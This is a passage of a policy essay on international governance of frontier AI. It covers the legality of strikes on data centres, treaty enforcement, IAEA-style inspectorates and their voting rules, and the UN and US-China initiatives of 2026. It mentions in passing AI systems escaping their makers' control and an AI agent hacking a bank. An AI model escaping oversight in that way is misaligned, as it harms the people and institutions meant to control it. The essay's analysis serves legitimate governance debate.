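| Measure | Against a member that breaks the treaty | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it AI chips | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it | The same |
| Suspending other treaty obligations towards it | Lawful for an injured state, if proportionate | Needs some other breach or a Security Council decision |
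| Disabling computers without physical damage | The treaty's consent may cover it | May violate its sovereignty, though states disagree about the limits |
| Bombing a data centre | Disputed, even with advance consent | Unlawful without Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence |

The draft nevertheless applies Article XII to countries that haven't signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the Charter, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to defend themselves pre-emptively. This extends self-defence well beyond imminent attacks, and the draft extends it further by saying that any unauthorised training above the legal limit "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. A non-signatory could therefore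 be attacked for training a model less powerful than one already publicly available.

A member that withdrew could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted, and it did not authorise force. The draft's other precedents include the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Council had authorised neither, so they show that powerful states take such actions but not that other states have agreed to allow them.

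A better rule would require members to get the Security Council's authorisation before using force against an outsider. With the United States and China already in agreement, only Britain, France or Russia could veto the request. The Council's approval would give the target a stronger reason to accept the decision than a treaty it had refused to sign. Seeking approval would also slow the response, which Scher and colleagues would consider a serious drawback.

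### When the attacker gains from the delay

Suppose the United States disabled a large Chinese training run, or China disabled an American one. The standard for judging either act is what a state with nothing to gain would have done, as it is for any overseer with interests of its own.

Such a state would have chosen its target based only on the danger. It would also have stopped American companies if they were doing equally risky work. An attacker that lets its own laboratories continue such work fails this test, however dangerous the foreign project is.

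A disinterested state would do only what was needed to end the danger. It would not copy the model before disabling it, or keep the project closed after inspectors confirmed that the fault was fixed. An attack timed to let the attacker's own companies catch up would be hard to explain except by self-interest.

The attacker's hardest task would be convincing others of its evidence, because much of it would be secret and the attacker would benefit if it were true. Neutral inspectors could help, but they make mistakes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who had earlier been too reassuring about Iraq discovered that it had hidden a large nuclear programme from them. An attacker therefore can't be expected to treat a clean report as final, but it should have to explain why its own evidence is better.

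A state must meet the tests of necessity and proportionality even if its motives are good. If it had never offered to pause its own project in return for a pause by its rival, it could hardly claim that force was its last resort. Proportionality requires it to consider the harm to everyone who depends on the target. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also store hospital records and process bank payments. And because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an attack by either on the other could start a war that kills millions, even if the attack itself kills nobody.

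### Whether sincere belief changes the answer

Some people who support drastic action believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that would mean 800 million expected deaths. Governments refuse to accept far smaller risks from nuclear power stations.

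Someone who believes that an AI project could cause human extinction can argue that the usual rules assume a victim can still defend itself after the first attack, which extinction would make impossible. Stopping the project would also save the target country's own people. Their government may accept risks for them, but it has no right to accept a risk of extinction for the rest of the world. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in the extreme case where a state's survival was at stake.

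Every state can use the same argument. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. A Chinese general could sincerely cite that estimate as grounds for destroying Anthropic's data centres. Most Americans would reject that justification, and they would need a reason that didn't apply equally to an American attack on China.

An attack also wouldn't remove the whole risk. Suppose a project had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and destroying it would cut this to 8 per cent because the work would resume elsewhere. If the attack also had a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would add more risk of war than it removed of extinction. Someone who accepted these estimates might still favour the attack, because nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But all three numbers are invented, and a real government's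 estimates would be little better.

A government that attacks out of sincere fear of extinction is less blameworthy, but its sincerity doesn't make up for missing evidence or authority. That fear does give it a strong reason to act early by peaceful means, including stopping dangerous work at home. If it asks a rival to stop while its own companies continue, others have good reason to doubt that extinction is its main fear. Fear of losing a position of power is a weaker ground for force, because people elsewhere may be no worse off under a new leading power.

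### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state that is ahead in AI can weaken the case for attack by making its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, don't consider whether a state could earn some trust.

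The United States doesn't have to reassure its rivals completely, because they may doubt that AI can give one country decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it. The overall chance that the United States would destroy it this way is then 10 per cent. If American restraint lowered the third figure to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 4 per cent, which might be too low for the rival to risk war even if it would have done so at 10 per cent.

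Promises alone may achieve little. Patell and Guest identify two problems:

- Power can change what a promise is worth. A penalty that restrains the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger.
- Leaders and their aims change. A rival might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect anyone to become more aggressive once victory looked easy.

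A government could make its promises harder to break by making them publicly, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival, though some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Their more immediate ideas include diplomacy, rules on the government's internal use of AI, and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the instructions that shape a model's behaviour.

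Some Americans would object to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit too, because a war with a near-equal power would do it terrible harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

Private companies build American frontier AI, but rival countries may see little difference between these companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American national power. They probably also noticed when the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to force Anthropic to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare. A government that wants to be seen as restrained has to be careful how it treats companies that already restrain themselves.

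If the leading state offered credible limits and its rival ignored them, the rival could not claim to have tried everything before attacking. But a promise not to dominate other countries doesn't prevent an AI system from escaping its makers' control. To ease fears of that, the leading state would have to let outsiders, including people from countries it doesn't trust, check its safeguards.

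## Proposals for an international oversight body

Rival governments could ask an international body to check their AI projects, as they already do with nuclear plants and chemical factories. Its inspectors might be neutral, but governments would still sit on its board, fund it and decide how to respond when a country breaks the rules. Their interests would therefore affect the body mainly through its membership and voting rules.

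### Five designs

Proposals differ in their details, but most resemble one of these:

| Design | What it does | Members | Who pays | Inspectors | How it decides | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses the evidence on risks | Experts from many countries | UN members and donors | None | The experts agree on a text | None |
| Inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states keep agreed limits | Any state that joins | Member states, the rich ones paying most | Its own staff | A board votes | Publicity, loss of benefits, referral to the Security Council |
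| Certifier of national regimes | Checks that each state regulates its own developers properly | Any state that joins | Member states | A few auditors, who check the national regulators | A board votes on each certificate | Loss of access to chips or markets |
| US-led alliance | Builds frontier AI under shared rules | The United States and its allies | Governments and companies | The partners' own safety and security staff | The partners agree, with the United States the strongest | Expulsion, loss of chips |
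| Joint research project | Builds frontier AI in a shared laboratory | Rivals as well as allies | Member states, the rich ones paying most | It would need outside ones | A council votes | Loss of access to the results |

A scientific panel is the easiest kind of oversight body to set up and the hardest to abuse, since it has no powers. But it learns only what developers publish or choose to show it. Governments can also distort its reports if they control the wording. Governments approve the main summary of each UN climate assessment line by line, which gives oil-exporting countries a chance to weaken it.

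An international body could send its own staff to inspect data centres, or it could examine the national regulators that do the inspecting. The International Civil Aviation Organization takes the second approach, auditing countries' aviation authorities and not their airlines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines the two approaches. Under its proposal, an International AI Agency would monitor how well states regulate frontier AI, and states without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a similar system of certificates and trade restrictions.

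Certification keeps most secrets within the home country, so governments should find it easier to accept. But it relies on the home government, which may be lenient with companies it buys from and taxes. A certifier could guard against this by repeating a random share of the national inspections, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Withholding chips could be a strong penalty because so few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control. However, the United States and its allies dominate that supply chain, so they could impose the penalty on almost any other country with little risk of facing it themselves. The penalty would also be much weaker if better algorithms let developers manage with fewer chips, as Belfield acknowledges.

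Belfield proposes a US-led alliance that would train frontier models in secure facilities that governments and companies share. He argues this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to big companies or to one state. Member states would have more reason to accept the alliance because they would have some say in it. But China would probably see the alliance as a stronger competitor, and agreements with adversaries come last in his plan.

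A joint project that included China would avoid this problem. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has a vote on the council. But a project that builds frontier AI would need an outside overseer as much as any company does, because its member governments would otherwise be judging their own work.

### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in 1957. Under the statute, the agency must promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts its help to military ends. The agency helps poorer countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and power, which gives them a reason to belong. Belfield likewise wants his AI agency to promote research and share benefits as well as monitor.

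About 180 states belong to the IAEA, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. Each year the outgoing board chooses 13 members, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology. All the member states elect the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The leading nuclear powers therefore keep their seats year after year but can't outvote everyone else. Each board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, so it can put pressure on the agency by paying late.

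The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency appoints a Director General, subject to the approval of the full membership, to run a staff of about 2,500. The agency's statute forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from any government. A state can still reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it.

The inspectors' right to enter a country comes from that country's safeguards agreement with the agency. Under the standard agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its records with what they find, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Because Iraq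 had hidden work at undeclared sites, the agency introduced an optional additional protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency report to the Director General, who reports to the board. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must tell all the member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can suspend the state's benefits, but only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. The board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993, and the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

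An AI inspectorate would probably count chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. It could send people to count them and require new chips to support location checks, which estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its activity. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

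Some of the IAEA's methods would work badly for AI. If someone steals plutonium, less of it remains in the store, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Limits on computing power also go out of date, so they can't provide a fixed threshold like the 25 kilograms. The board would have to keep revising them, and its members would have an interest in the result of each revision.

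### Iran's dispute with the inspectors

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and the board passed it by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

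Iran said the resolution had prepared the way for the attack and accused the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of bias. Grossi said during the bombing that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iranian officials thought this statement came too late.

Iran had an obvious interest in discrediting the inspectors, who had been asking about the uranium since 2019, and the timing of an attack has no bearing on whether their measurements were right. Iran's complaint about the board deserves more sympathy. One of the resolution's four sponsors was bombing Iran ten days after the vote, so a state deciding whether to cooperate had reason to fear what its enemies would do with an honest report. Israel, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't have to open its own weapons sites to anyone.

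In September 2025 Grossi also confirmed that he would run for UN Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post, so he had a reason to please Russia and China as well as the United States. His candidacy therefore doesn't show which of them he favoured, if any. But an inspectorate's head shouldn't need the support of governments whose disputes he reports on. An AI inspectorate could bar its head from seeking another international post until some years after leaving.

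Iran suspended its cooperation in July 2025, and the inspectors left. Some returned in August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The agreement collapsed after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions and the board demanded, again by 19 votes to 3, that Iran account for its enriched uranium. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, inspectors had for more than eight months been unable to verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

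The sanctions returned under an unusual voting rule from 2015. Once a party to that year's nuclear deal complained about Iran, the old sanctions would resume after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop this, because any other permanent member could veto that vote. But they could still refuse to enforce the sanctions. They denied that the three European governments were entitled to use the procedure, and refused to recognise the sanctions.

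The same could happen in AI. Suppose inspectors reported that a Chinese developer had exceeded an agreed limit, and saboteurs working for the United States struck the developer's data centre the next day. China would probably expel the inspectors even if they had done nothing wrong. A treaty could reduce the danger by forbidding members to attack a site under inspection and suspending the vote of any member that did.

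### One inspection under four voting rules

To see whom different rules favour, imagine an AI inspectorate with a 35-member board. Besides the United States and China, the board has 13 reliable US allies, seven reliable Chinese allies, and 13 members, including Brazil, that usually abstain when the two disagree. The board receives three accusations of a secret training run above the agreed limit, each backed by equally good evidence. China makes the accusation about a run in Texas. The United States makes the other two, about runs in Brazil and in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres.

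| Rule | Texas | Guizhou | Brazil | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Refused, 8 to 14 | Approved, 14 to 8 | Approved, by 14 to 9 at worst | The larger bloc |
| Security Council vote | Refused by American veto | Refused by Chinese veto | Approved if nine members agree and no permanent member objects | The five permanent members and their friends |
| Joint US-Chinese approval | Refused by the United States | Refused by China | Approved only if China agrees | The United States and China |
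| Inspection unless three-quarters object | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | The accuser |

Under the simple majority rule, equal evidence is treated unequally because the United States has more friends than China. Counting abstentions as votes against would help a little. An inspection would then need 18 votes, so the United States would have to win over four undecided members, and China would have to win over ten. Both countries would have reason to offer those members aid or threaten their trade. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent when it took a temporary seat on the Council.

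If inspections required a Security Council vote, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, could veto inspections of themselves. Russia, Britain and France would also have vetoes, for reasons that have little to do with their part in building frontier AI. If inspections instead required joint approval by Washington and Beijing, the two could block inspections of themselves and still agree to inspect everyone else. Brazil, for example, would have no say even over inspections on its own territory.

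The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a vote to block an inspection rather than to approve one. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of another, and the treaty's 41-member council has 12 hours to stop it. That takes three-quarters of all the council's members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote. Under the same rule, blocking an inspection on the imaginary board would take 27 votes. If China asked to inspect the data centre in Texas, the 13 members friendly to the United States would be one vote short of blocking it even if all 13 undecided members joined them.

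This rule prevents a powerful country from using its friends to avoid scrutiny, but it also makes harassment easier. A rival could demand repeated inspections to interrupt work or pick up secrets. The convention allows the council to make an accuser pay for an abusive inspection, but that cost would be trivial compared with the value of what a company could learn about a competitor's next model. An annual limit on each country's demands, together with managed access, would be a better protection.

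States had reasons to leave challenge inspections unused for so long. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it got its evidence, and it can expect a demand for an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, it will have helped clear a state that may be cheating. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a more cautious rule that requires at least 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection, but the treaty has never taken effect.

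The United States and China could also avoid votes on inspections by consenting to them in advance. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year without asking a council. A similar quota for data centres would protect the United States and China from being outvoted. Other countries would still need a way to raise suspicions of their own.

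Penalties should be harder to approve than inspections, because a mistaken penalty does more harm. An inspectorate could let an accuser start an inspection easily but require a large majority for sanctions, including members from neither camp. A vote cannot force a country to admit inspectors, however. If the United States refused to let them into the Texas site, the board could publish the refusal and ask members to respond, who would then have to decide whether to confront Washington.

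### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI but no inspectorate. In 2024 an advisory body proposed several new institutions to Secretary-General António Guterres, including a small AI office at the UN. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and approved its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. In the UN's *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, Guterres presents the panel as a way to replace "hype and fear with shared evidence".

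In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Its first report went to governments in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports Guterres's summary that safeguards were trailing the technology's capabilities. The panel issued a brief on 21 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, and another on 22 November about countries' ability to test AI for themselves. It plans a fuller report for 2027. The panel can't make developers open their records, and Guterres could only encourage AI laboratories to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

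The clearest official proposal for stronger oversight came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

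Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal by its launch on 21 September, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, and that the appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds.

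The signatories have interests too. Few of them host a leading developer, so most would gain influence over foreign companies and lose little if new rules slowed those companies down. They are also exposed to attacks by systems they don't control, which is a good reason to want a say. Supporting the same rules for their own developers would be better evidence of their sincerity.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and companies can carry on in the meantime. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already restrain the companies by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. He is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty, but those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, and they don't give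 one country a way to check that another is keeping a limit.

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council on 23 September. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), they called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tougher measures, including licences and a halt to the most dangerous work. Altman and Amodei were asking for rules that would apply to their own firms, whereas Delangue spoke for a firm that their industry had harmed. The Council could hear the companies' evidence without letting them choose the standards.

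Two days later the United States and China announced arrangements of their own. One was a dialogue that the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise largely agree. The two countries would discuss risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) links the November meeting to that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

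US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

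A channel for reporting incidents between the two governments could stop one from mistaking the other's escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to a rival, so it may keep quiet. Neither government has announced a way to check what the other leaves out, and other countries have no right to a warning.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within the next year, a framework for managing AI's risks with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would cover common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models (UA.News, *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*).

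Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the final statement is a political appeal without fixed financial commitments, and that there was no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to join. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, he said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI.

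### The American objection

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. American officials argue that a distant bureaucracy would slow useful work. At the UN a year later, Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts.

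Trump gave reporters a blunter reason after Xi's visit, saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he also promised not to slow AI development.

A UN body would give governments that don't answer to voters some power over American companies. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the consent of such governments does little to make the body legitimate. An authoritarian state might use inspections to collect secrets, or try to turn safety rules into rules about what a model may output. This is a good argument for a narrow mandate, for example one limited to loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a weaker one against having any international body.

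Guterres said in Barbados that national approaches could differ, as long as countries used comparable tests and common terms and learned from each other's serious incidents, so he isn't asking for one central regulator. The American government already expects to discuss testing with China, so it needs a better reason for refusing to discuss it with Canada and Germany, which both signed the Nordic appeal.

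Washington might refuse inspectors because it wants to stay ahead, but that doesn't justify the refusal to people elsewhere who could be harmed by an American accident. In 1946, by contrast, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and it could count on a friendly majority in the UN. The Soviet Union refused. China might object to an AI cap for similar reasons if the cap took effect while the United States was ahead.

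### The objections of states without a seat

Countries that don't build frontier AI fear that others will write the rules for them. The scientific panel found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent (iTnews, *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*). At the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Guterres said that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later that month he told an audience in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*).

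Certification could leave poor countries worse off. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body of about 40 members, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Listed countries may find it harder to borrow or trade, although most have no seat on the task force. If an AI certifier worked the same way, a poor country could lose access to chips because it couldn't afford a regulator, and the countries that already had chips would have one less competitor.

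Supporters of a small body can reply that 193 governments would decide slowly and leak secrets, and that countries with no frontier developers have little expertise to offer. The IAEA partly addresses the concern about size with a 35-member board that can act for 180 members and has elected seats for every region. The risk of leaks is a reason to limit who reads the inspectors' evidence, but not who chooses the inspectors.

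The point about expertise is only partly true. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the scientific panel, said in Barbados that AI models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in Bridgetown or Nairobi might find a failure that a laboratory in San Francisco would miss. But they would need staff and computers. Gill reports that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six. Guterres wants a fund of about $3 billion to close such gaps, but the Barbados statement named no donors. If a few rich states or AI companies paid for it, they could influence the new testers too.

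Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants small states to have protection that doesn't depend on a seat. She said that an AI company should be liable if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that a government buying an AI system should be able to switch it off, as a condition of the purchase. A supplier could easily refuse such terms to a country of fewer than 300,000 people. Refusing would be harder if many countries asked together, as France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested in a message to the summit. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his own appeal on AI security before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A group of buyers could start doing this without American or Chinese approval, but it would not let them inspect a model that nobody had offered for sale.
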